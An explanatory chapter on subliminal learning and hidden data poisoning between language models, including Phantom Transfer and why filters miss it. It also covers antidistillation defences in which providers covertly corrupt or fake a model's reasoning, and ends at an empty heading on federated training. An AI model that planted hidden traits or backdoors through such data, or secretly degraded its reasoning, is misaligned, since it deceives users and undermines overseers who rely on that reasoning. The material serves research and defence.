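In the attacks described so far, the bias or backdoor left some mark on the data. An advertisement in a review summary, for example, is easy to find once someone looks for it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can also acquire a teacher's preference from lists of numbers that never refer to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

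### Owls in a list of numbers

The teacher and student in the experiment are copies of the same language model. To create the teacher, the researchers give one copy a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation) that makes it favour owls. They then show it a few numbers and ask it to continue the list. A filter keeps only answers that consist entirely of numbers in a strict format. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists.

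Researchers ask the student many questions about its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Those control students also trained on number lists, so the difference must come from the particular numbers the biased teacher wrote.

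Misaligned teachers, which give malicious or dangerous answers, passed on their behaviour in the same way as teachers with a harmless fondness for owls. Scientific American reports that the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers were still more likely to give harmful answers.

The effect also appeared in data closer to what developers use. Students acquired a preference from a teacher's code as well as from its numbers. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning. The student still became misaligned. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* notes that control students trained on similar reasoning from aligned teachers did not.

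Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, placed examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The *Nature* version states the condition a little more loosely, requiring the base models to be the same or "behaviourally matched".

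This limits the danger between large and small models, because two models with different numbers of parameters can't start from identical weights. Subliminal learning therefore mainly concerns developers who train one copy of a model on another's output, or a new version on an old version's output. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out an exception in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*: developers sometimes build a student's starting weights from its teacher's.

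### Why matching numbers can pass on a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer of this kind is to be expected when teacher and student share their starting weights. Call these weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small training step towards its trait:

θ_T = θ₀ + a · g, where g = −∇L(θ₀)

L is a loss that falls as the model shows more of the trait, ∇L is its gradient, and a is a small positive number. The student then takes one small step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all. If Δθ_S is the resulting change in the student's weights, then

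g · Δθ_S ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the total is positive, the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, and its own trait loss falls by roughly that amount.

The reason is easiest to see if the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. On the chosen inputs, the teacher's outputs have shifted by about a · Jg. A gradient step of size b then changes the student's weights by Δθ_S = ab · JᵀJg, and so

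g · Δθ_S = ab · ‖Jg‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student is matching. The inputs affect it only through J, so replacing questions about owls with lists of numbers changes its size but never makes it negative.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, u and v. Its score for "owl" is 2u + v, and its score for a certain number is u − v. Teacher and student both start at u = v = 1, with an owl score of 3 and a number score of 0. Training on owls moves the teacher to u = 1.2 and v = 1.1, which raises its owl score to 3.5 and, as a side effect, its number score to 0.1. The student trains only on the teacher's number score. A gradient step that matches that score exactly moves the student to u = 1.05 and v = 0.95, which also raises its owl score to 3.05.

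The student has copied the number exactly but acquired only a tenth of the change in preference. If it also had to match an output equal to u, it could do so only by adopting the teacher's weights, and would then acquire the whole change. But a student from a different base model might compute its number score as v − u. Training it to output the same number, 0.1, would move it to u = 0.95 and v = 1.05 and lower its owl score to 2.95.

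*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that holds near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. The theorem sets no minimum size for the effect, so a student could move towards the trait without ever showing it. It also assumes that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly, but the language-model students trained on sampled text from which a filter had removed some answers.

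Kitkana and Arora tested whether the alignment lasts over many steps, using Cloud and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no digImages or digit scores, the student recognised 55.3% of the test digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

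The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved its digit recognition, but in 78% of cases they had a small component in that direction. When the researchers removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the three extra outputs just as well. A developer who watched only how closely a student imitated its teacher therefore could not tell whether an unwanted trait had been passed on.

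This also makes the transfer hard to prevent during training. *Liminal Training* reports that small Qwen students acquire a trait within the first 10 to 20 steps, and proposes keeping the student's predictions close to its original ones during those steps. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, this method delayed the transfer but left final accuracy at 49.0%.

### Why the base model matters

The transfer does not seem to depend on a meaningful link between the numbers and the animals, such as a teacher that favours cats writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested for such a link by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy model as teacher and student. If the transfer relied on meaning, the noise should have blurred the association and weakened the transfer.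 Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that the numbers depend on accidental quirks in the weights, and that only a student with the same quirks can turn the numbers back into a preference. It would also explain why, in earlier experiments they cite, shuffling the numbers in each list destroyed the signal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the trait passes to the student as a steering vector, a fixed set of values that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. The researchers measured the average change that a trait prompt made to the teacher's activations. When they cancelled that change while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students hardly acquired the trait. When they added the change to a model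 with no trait prompt, its numbers passed the trait on. The students had developed a vector closely aligned with the teacher's, and undoing it removed more than half of the acquired preference.

Their account also covers the cases where a preference did not transfer. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when the researchers added them directly to Qwen, and students did not acquire those preferences either. A model's own vectors usually helped it predict its own biased numbers, but vectors from OLMo, an open model from a different family, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

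This finding may not hold for every model. Hadley and Gultepe found the vector in students only when they created the teacher with a steering vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the preference passed at least as well in the case they examined closely, but they found no matching vector. The two teams mostly looked for the student's vector in different models, which may explain the disagreement.

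Identical starting weights are not strictly necessary. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the digit experiment with students whose inner layers were random or whose architecture differed from the teacher's. The students still learned to recognise digits, as long as they shared the teacher's output layers and had enough extra outputs to match. When the researchers randomised the layer that produces the digit scores, accuracy fell to chance. So although using different base models has reliably blocked the effect in the language models tested so far, this is not a general rule.

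### Does it happen only with LoRA?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect in language models comes from how researchers train the student. In most experiments with open models, they train a LoRA adapter rather than the whole model. An adapter's rank is the width of its two thin matrices, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The team trained Qwen students at many ranks, each on 10,000 number lists. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. The effect faded at ranks well below or above the best one. It disappeared when the team trained all the model's weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

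They also found that the preference depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students with rank 32 adapters named the wolf when their teacher favoured wolves. The system prompts differed mainly in whether they introduced the model as Qwen or as ChatGPT.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
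| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference is strong only when training and testing use the same named system prompt. The other figures vary mostly by column, so they probably reflect how each prompt affects the model regardless of training. In effect, the system prompt triggers a backdoor that nobody designed. Someone who tested the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt under the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it disliked wolves.

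The claim about LoRA itself has held up less well. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for all ranks, but with their scaling, lower ranks need larger steps. When the learning rate is tuned for each rank, even the lowest ranks acquire the trait from 10,000 lists. Higher ranks need more data, but all of them acquire it from 250,000 lists, and full training catches up as the number approaches a million. The additional lists have to be new, since at high ranks forty passes over the same 10,000 lists have less effect than two passes over about 26,000.

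The digit experiments also suggest that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, since those networks had no adapters. LoRA seems only to make it easier.

The need for variety fits a finding, cited by Brockers and colleagues, that about 5% of the tokens carried most of the signal. These tokens are where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Each one rules out some preferences, so a student needs many distinct examples to narrow them down to one. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) likewise treats the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from noisy observations, and says demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

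Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is fragile is better supported. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe, who used 30,000 lists and tuned their settings, got Llama 3.1 students to name the target animal almost every time. Blank and colleagues got the effect only with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They mention other researchers who got it without one, but they could not reproduce that result. Because the effect varies with these training details, an attacker could not rely on subliminal learning with a student whose training is unknown. For the same reason, a developer who trains one student on a dataset and sees nothing wrong has weak evidence that the next student will be safe.

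### A bias hidden in short answers

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to work between model families. The teacher model answers ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset instead of continuing lists of numbers. The researchers instruct it to favour a particular person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. They then discard answers that refer to the target or that a judge model rates as even slightly favourable to it. The rest looks like a dataset for teaching concise writing. A typical example answers a request to convert 15° Celsius to Fahrenheit with "59°".

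Each student answered 50 questions about its favourites, and its score was how often it named the target. With a Gemma 3 teacher and 20,000 examples, a Qwen3-14B student named Ronald Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. Llama 3.1 scored 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism, and Gemma 4 scored 6% and 38%. Students trained on clean versions of the data all scored 0%. Gemma 4, which is from the teacher's own family, was the most resistant to the Reagan trait but nearly the least resistant to the Catholicism one, so someone receiving the data can't choose a safe student by its developer.

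Larger students picked up more of these biases. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on answers from GPT-4.1 Mini, for 30 public figures.

The mechanism probably differs from the one behind the number lists. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all models learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing, and that faint traces of these associations remain in the answers. Two answers from the dataset favouring the United Kingdom give an idea of such traces. One offers sympathy with "Oh, love, how dreadful", and the other lists "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. A judge with full knowledge of the attack removed both answers, but subtler cues may have remained.

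The effect was stronger when requests left more room for style, which supports this explanation. A Gemma 3 student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones. But when the researchers used a steering vector to make a teacher openly favourable to the target, its unfiltered answers mostly had less effect than the carefully filtered ones. They call this result confusing, and nobody has yet identified which features of the text matter.

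### Eleven defences on the data

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven ways of cleaning the data before training. For six of them, the table shows the share of answers that named the target, with a GPT-4.1 student and a Gemma 3 teacher. One of the eleven, removing 10% of the examples at random, serves as the comparison for the others.

| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
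|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% removed | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Unusual words removed, judged against ordinary Alpaca answers | 74% | 86% | 10% | 54% |
| Unusual words removed, judged against a clean copy of the dataset | 80% | 88% | 20% | 52% |
| Judge model that did not know the attack | 74% | 74% | 31% | 58% |
| Judge model told the method and the target | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Another model paraphrased every answer | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

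The word-count filters discard whole examples, not single words. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. Paraphrasing reduced the rate by more than that for some targets. In a GPT-4.1 Mini student, it cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and for Stalin from 59% to 22%, although the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing is the most useful of these treatments, but it doesn't make the data safe.

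The judge and word-count filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, though both caught every example of a conventional backdoor that relies on a strange word. The attackers had already cleaned their dataset three times using the same judge model and a description of the attack, so the informed judge was largely repeating a test that the data had passed. A judge from another developer might do somewhat better. The researchers did not formally test human readers.

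Four other defences convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for unusual groups or outliers. They left attack success rates between 30% and 82% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Such methods normally rely on most of the data being clean, which wasn't the case here. The last defence was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. It correctly identified an example as clean or as carrying one of the four biases only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the bias towards Stalin but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

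The main datasets were wholly poisoned, meaning that every answer came from the biased teacher. The attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, by contrast, required poisoning only 0.25% of a teacher's data. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. A contractor who used this method to slip a few examples into a large dataset could therefore expect little effect.

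The owner of a teacher model is in a better position, because in ordinary distillation all the answers come from one teacher. So is anyone who can rewrite every answer before it reaches the student. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier account of the work, guessed that mixing such answers with ordinary examples of helpful, harmless behaviour would make it hard to produce a blatantly harmful model. But the researchers also built a subtler version, in which the bias appears mainly when a certain subject comes up. It worked with 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, even after the informed judge or the paraphrasing model had processed the data.

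### What reading or filtering the data can establish

Reading the data can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because what a student model learns depends on more than the text. The same number lists make one model prefer owls and leave another unchanged.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further by leaving out the teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers and estimated how training on each one would affect a student's favourite animal. Excluding some of the numbers from training changed the animal the student named. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model. The random numbers contained no bias for a reader to find, so the influence came entirely from the choice of which ones to use.

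The effect of poisoned data can also depend on the data mixed with it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all with a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When they diluted the cheating examples to 20% of the dataset by adding clean examples with a normal system prompt, the rate rose to 16% under the first prompt and did not change under the normal one.

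Their explanation is that the programming task and the special prompt always occur together in the poisoned data, so training tends to tie the bad behaviour to the task rather than the prompt. Adding clean examples of similar tasks, without the special prompt or the cheating, makes the model tie the behaviour to the prompt instead. An auditor could therefore train a test model on a suspicious dataset alone, find no effect and approve it, and the developer could then create a backdoor by adding clean data. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, and the Phantom Transfer results show that dilution can also weaken a poison. Still, a check is more informative if it covers the complete mixture that the student will train on.

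It is also more informative if it uses the student's own starting weights. Hadley and Gultepe computed the average gradient that biased number lists produced in the original model, before any training, and found that it correlated with the teacher's steering vector. This worked only for teachers they had biased with such a vector. They also knew which vector to look for, so an auditor who doesn't know the trait would have a harder task.

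Filtering is still worthwhile because it removes obvious problems, such as strange trigger words and openly biased answers. Paraphrasing goes further because it replaces the teacher's exact wording, but the paraphrasing model has to be trustworthy. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning from paraphrases written by the biased teacher. A developer who cleans a teacher's data with another copy of that teacher could put the trait back.

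Records of where the data came from can provide some information that isn't in the text. The *Nature* version of the owl study recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour. If the records show that a list of numbers came from a model unrelated to the student, subliminal learning is unlikely. The same record would be much less reassuring for ordinary written answers, since Phantom Transfer passed from Gemma to GPT, Llama and Qwen.

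## What happens when a provider corrupts its own model's outputs to stop copying?

In the attacks described so far, whoever corrupted the teacher wanted the student to misbehave. A provider may instead corrupt its own model's answers so that competitors who train on them get a poor student, while customers still find the answers useful.

Providers worry most about reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, because a student model learns more from these than from the answer alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude models to three Chinese laboratories, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objects partly for commercial reasons, since copying a model takes a fraction of the time and money needed to develop one. The company also argues that copied models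 are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make bioweapons.

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) add that providers hide token probabilities and summarise reasoning because they fear copying, so honest users also lose access to the probabilities and full reasoning. A provider could keep showing its model's reasoning if that reasoning were readable but useless for training.

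### Antidistillation sampling

The method changes which token the teacher picks. The provider has to know which tokens would harm a student, but it has never seen the student. It therefore uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the real one, like the shadow model in the backdoor attacks on distillation. It also needs a loss, ℓ, that measures how badly the proxy does on the task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems with known solutions.

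In principle, the provider could train the proxy for one step on each candidate token and measure how much ℓ rises. That would be far too slow, because it means a separate training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small training step on token x, the change in ℓ is proportional to

∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)

where θ stands for the proxy's weights and p(x; θ) for its probability of token x. A dot product is the same in either order, so this number also describes something much easier to measure: how fast log p(x) rises as the proxy's weights move in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Instead of training on every token to see which ones damage the proxy, the provider can damage the proxy slightly and see which tokens become more likely.

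The procedure is as follows:

1. The provider computes g = ∇ℓ(θ) once and saves a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number. This copy is slightly worse at the task.
2. At each position in the answer, it runs both copies on the text so far and computes Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε for every token.
3. It adds λ · Δ(x) to the teacher's log-probability for each token (divided by the temperature, as usual), converts the results back into probabilities and samples a token.
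4. It appends the token to the answer and returns to step 2.

The strength setting λ determines how much the harm to the proxy counts against the teacher's own preferences. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and Δ is −1, 1 and 0. Training on token A would help a student and training on token B would hurt it. With these invented numbers, the teacher samples from the following probabilities:

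| Strength λ | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

At low strength, the teacher still usually writes the token it originally ranked highest, and the harm comes from small shifts in probability among plausible tokens. At a strength of 0.5, it already writes an alternative more often than that token. If the original token was the correct next step in a calculation, the customer gets a worse answer too.

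Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and two models of about 3 billion parameters each, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while the student ended up less accurate than it had been before distillation, so the harm carried over to a student from a different family than the proxy. When the researchers instead spoiled the answers by raising the temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the student.

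*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the trade-off at a drop of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. Few companies could impose that loss of accuracy on every customer. Other proposals try to leave the final answer unchanged, or corrupt only the answers sent to suspected copiers.

### Corrupting the reasoning and sparing the answer

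In *DOGe* (short for defensive output generation), Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal values into logits. They train the teacher to keep writing correct text while making its predictions during the reasoning, but not the final answer, differ as much as possible from those of several proxy students. They report that the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved, while students trained on its text did far worse.

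DOGe needs no extra computation when the model generates text. Because the change is in the weights, a developer could also apply it before releasing a model for download, although anyone who has the weights could presumably retrain the layer. The theoretical case for DOGe is weak, so its support comes from the experiments. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that students will perform worse, but they assume that whatever is hard for the proxies to learn is also hard for other students, which is most of what they set out to prove.

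In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning so that it kept its meaning and answer but was less useful for training a student. A plain-language instruction already worked well. To improve on it, they had a model propose new instructions, trained proxy students on the resulting text, and gave the model feedback on how much each instruction had lowered the students' accuracy. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or rose.

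Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a link between a trigger and a response that the provider can later test for in a suspect's model. They detected it reliably, with almost no false alarms. The watermark is in effect a backdoor that serves as evidence of copying. Anyone who trains on such answers has to trust the provider to make it harmless.

The newest of these methods, from Ngo and Chattopadhyay's *Antidistillation is Cheap* (November 2026), builds on an earlier finding that students improve largely by copying a teacher's style of reasoning. It adds steering vectors to the teacher's activations to push the teacher into one of four awkward styles: thinking aloud, digressing to an irrelevant problem, following a wrong path before correcting itself, or using dense jargon. The style varies randomly between requests, so a copier can't easily learn to recognise it.

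With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher and a mixture of all four styles, the accuracy of three of the four students on a school mathematics test fell by between 9% and just over 11%. The strongest student's accuracy fell by about 6% to 7%. A single style sometimes had a larger effect than the mixture. Digressions reduced one student's accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher scored highest on that test when it digressed. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

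These results can't be ranked against each other because the teachers, students and tests differed. Ma and colleagues found that stronger students lost more, and suggested that they learn the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay's strongest student lost the least. Stylistic corruption would be least useful against the companies that providers worry about most if stronger students do resist it.

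Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose corrupting answers only for users flagged by a detector. They did not build the detector, but they simulated an imperfect one by altering only some of the student's training answers. Accuracy fell clearly when at least 75% of the answers were altered, but with 50% or fewer altered, students did about as well as those trained on normal answers. A copier who spreads requests over many accounts would therefore escape most of the harm if half of those accounts went unnoticed. Draganov and colleagues similarly found that the effect of their hidden biases depended on the percentage of poisoned examples.

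### When does a defence count as broken?

Most tests of these defences assume a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that these tests are little evidence of how well a defence works against a determined copier. They want anyone making a claim about a defence to state how many calls the copier can make, how many different prompts the copier has, and what the service accepts and returns. For example, some services let a customer write the opening words of the model's answer. They set no limit on what the copier does with the answers afterwards, because the provider can't prevent it.

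They repeated the antidistillation experiment with the original models and 5,231 mathematics problems, using five strengths of the defence that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. The altered answers often contained repeated passages. Deleting these raised the student's accuracy above its undistilled level at every strength, including those at which the original evaluation had put it below. The copier can do this without extra calls or knowledge of the defence.

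The student recovered almost fully at the three lowest strengths when the copier could make at least twice as many calls as there were prompts and used them to ask again after wrong answers. Letting the copier also supply the first word of each answer raised accuracy by about another five percentage points. With enough calls, the student then recovered almost fully at all five strengths.

Libon and colleagues propose that an evaluation allow as many calls as an honest customer would need to get correct answers from the altered teacher. If each attempt succeeded 70% of the time, independently of earlier attempts, the average would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4 calls per problem, and roughly 7,500 for the whole set. The real number is higher because the teacher fails some problems repeatedly. This rule works against the provider, because the copier gets more calls the more a defence degrades the answers.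 At the higher defence strengths, those calls were enough for almost complete recovery.

The experiment covers only one defence and one kind of task. Asking again helps if the copier can tell which answers are wrong, which is easy for school mathematics but hard for essays or open research questions. Still, deleting repetitions required no answer key and accounted for much of the recovery.

Repetition also reveals that outputs have been corrupted. Ma and colleagues say that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text when it is strong enough to work, and that DOGe's text is sometimes unnatural too. Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced both methods and found nonsensical tokens, and sometimes words from another language in DOGe's text. Both teams were promoting alternatives, but Libon and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, still found the repetitions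 easy to detect.

An awkward style is less conspicuous, but a company copying the model can remove it through routine cleaning of its training data, without knowing the defence exists. An older paraphrasing program failed to repair Ngo and Chattopadhyay's altered answers, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded when told only to cut irrelevant material and keep every fact. Three of the four styles even became easier to learn from after the rewriting, possibly because the altered answers were long and detailed.

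Distillation is usually not the last stage of training. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) shows that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, can undo some defences that seem effective immediately after distillation.

### What US agencies advise and what companies do

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the copying of American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from these models. It recommends that US companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation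 attempts" to reduce the benefit of copying.

This may be difficult. According to the same advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers, switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. A copier who tests for altered answers can discard them, or collect more through another route. Spreading requests also makes it harder for a provider to corrupt the large share of answers that Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method requires.

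Anthropic's published defences mostly restrict access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, says that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes them as safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The fullest description comes from a Chinese financial news site, where 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, sets out three layers:

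- **Control over the reasoning.** On some models, customers with newer accounts can't edit the earlier conversation, which closes off one way of extracting hidden reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- **Classifiers.** A two-stage system looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. It wrongly flags under 0.1% of the time.
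- **Costs.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since late September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

None of these measures deliberately makes Claude's answers worse. 许 does say that the classifiers "repair" extraction attempts as well as block them, but doesn't explain what the repair involves. It may mean removing leaked reasoning from a reply, which would alter the reply without planting bad reasoning in it.

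Customers of such services often receive a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In a test that 许 reports, a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before distillation, we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries. Similarly, the 90 to 99 percent figure measures the data that copiers obtained, not how good their models became.

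OpenAI has taken much the same approach. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a company report in which attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's service drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and classifiers check whether the model leaks its reasoning through the commands it sends to other software.

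There is some evidence that Anthropic has done more than restrict access. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked source code from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to that analysis, the service silently added descriptions of fake software tools to the instructions in some sessions, presumably so that anyone recording the sessions for training would collect false information. This evidence comes from a third party's reading of the code rather than from Anthropic. But Anthropic said in its February post that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less effective for illicit distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers, a description that covers both altering outputs and hiding them.

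### Should a provider alter answers in secret?

The main argument for secrecy is that copiers adapt to any defense they can see. Anthropic describes a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that the company banned. Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a copier who is refused or banned knows to move on. Corrupted answers keep the copier paying, and the copier discovers the damage only after training and testing the student. By then, even a modest loss of accuracy might be expensive.

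This defense assumes that copiers don't check their data before training, but the agencies' account of the six companies suggests that those companies do. A small developer that doesn't check is more likely to train on the corrupted outputs, and so is an honest customer who has no reason to suspect them.

Even a detector with a low error rate can flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 copiers and 999 honest customers, so more than half of those receiving corrupted answers are honest. The 0.1% matches the upper limit that Anthropic gives for its classifiers, but those look for open attempts to extract reasoning. Copying through ordinary-looking prompts is harder to recognise. Anthropic says that a typical prompt from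 these campaigns can seem benign, and that the pattern appears only across tens of thousands of requests from coordinated accounts.

The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on the method. Antidistillation sampling makes more of the answers wrong when it is strong enough to hinder copying. Stylistic corruption leaves most answers correct, but the customer has to pay for digressions and read through them. Stylistic corruption could do more damage where people use the reasoning to supervise a model that acts on its own. O'Shei points out that the reasoning is often the first sign that such a model is going wrong. If the provider has inserted a false start, a supervisor may stop a system that was working properly, or learn to ignore genuine false starts.

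A researcher who runs thousands of test questions through a model could also look like someone trying to copy it. If the provider corrupted the answers, the researcher would publish a wrong score, and nobody would know to correct it.

Open restrictions also hurt honest users. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what a model has done. According to 许, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers block a few legitimate requests, which customers still pay for, and that some developers have had to update their software. But customers can see when a request fails and can then complain or go elsewhere, whereas they have no reason to do either if they don't know an answer was degraded. Methods for verifying a provider's outputs would help only if the provider had first declared which model and settings it was using.

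Savani and colleagues hoped that poisoning a model's reasoning would let providers show it instead of hiding it. This would be useful if the visible reasoning still reliably showed how the model reached its answer. However, every method here changes the reasoning, so customers get more text than a summary would provide but have less reason to trust it.

The safety case for corrupting outputs is also mixed. If copying spreads dangerous capabilities, a less capable copy is presumably less dangerous. But corrupting the reasoning doesn't restore the safeguards the copy lacks, and people who later use the copy are exposed to its errors even though they copied nothing themselves. Libon and colleagues add that a provider who overestimates such a defence may neglect better ones.

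A provider could protect honest customers by corrupting answers only when it is almost certain that an account belongs to a copier. But it would then miss more copiers, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay's student models were barely affected unless well over half of their training data had been altered. Nobody has yet shown that a detector can rarely flag honest customers and still catch that much of the copying. Until someone does, openly blocking suspicious requests looks like the better choice, because customers can at least see a provider's mistakes.

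## How can a client or server corrupt a model trained jointly?

A student model with one teacher depends entirely on that teacher being trustworthy. In federated training, honest clients' contributions dilute those of a dishonest client, and the server can compare contributions and give less weight to outliers. Both protections weaken when honest clients' contributions differ from one another, and neither works against a dishonest server.

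### Changing predictions before upload

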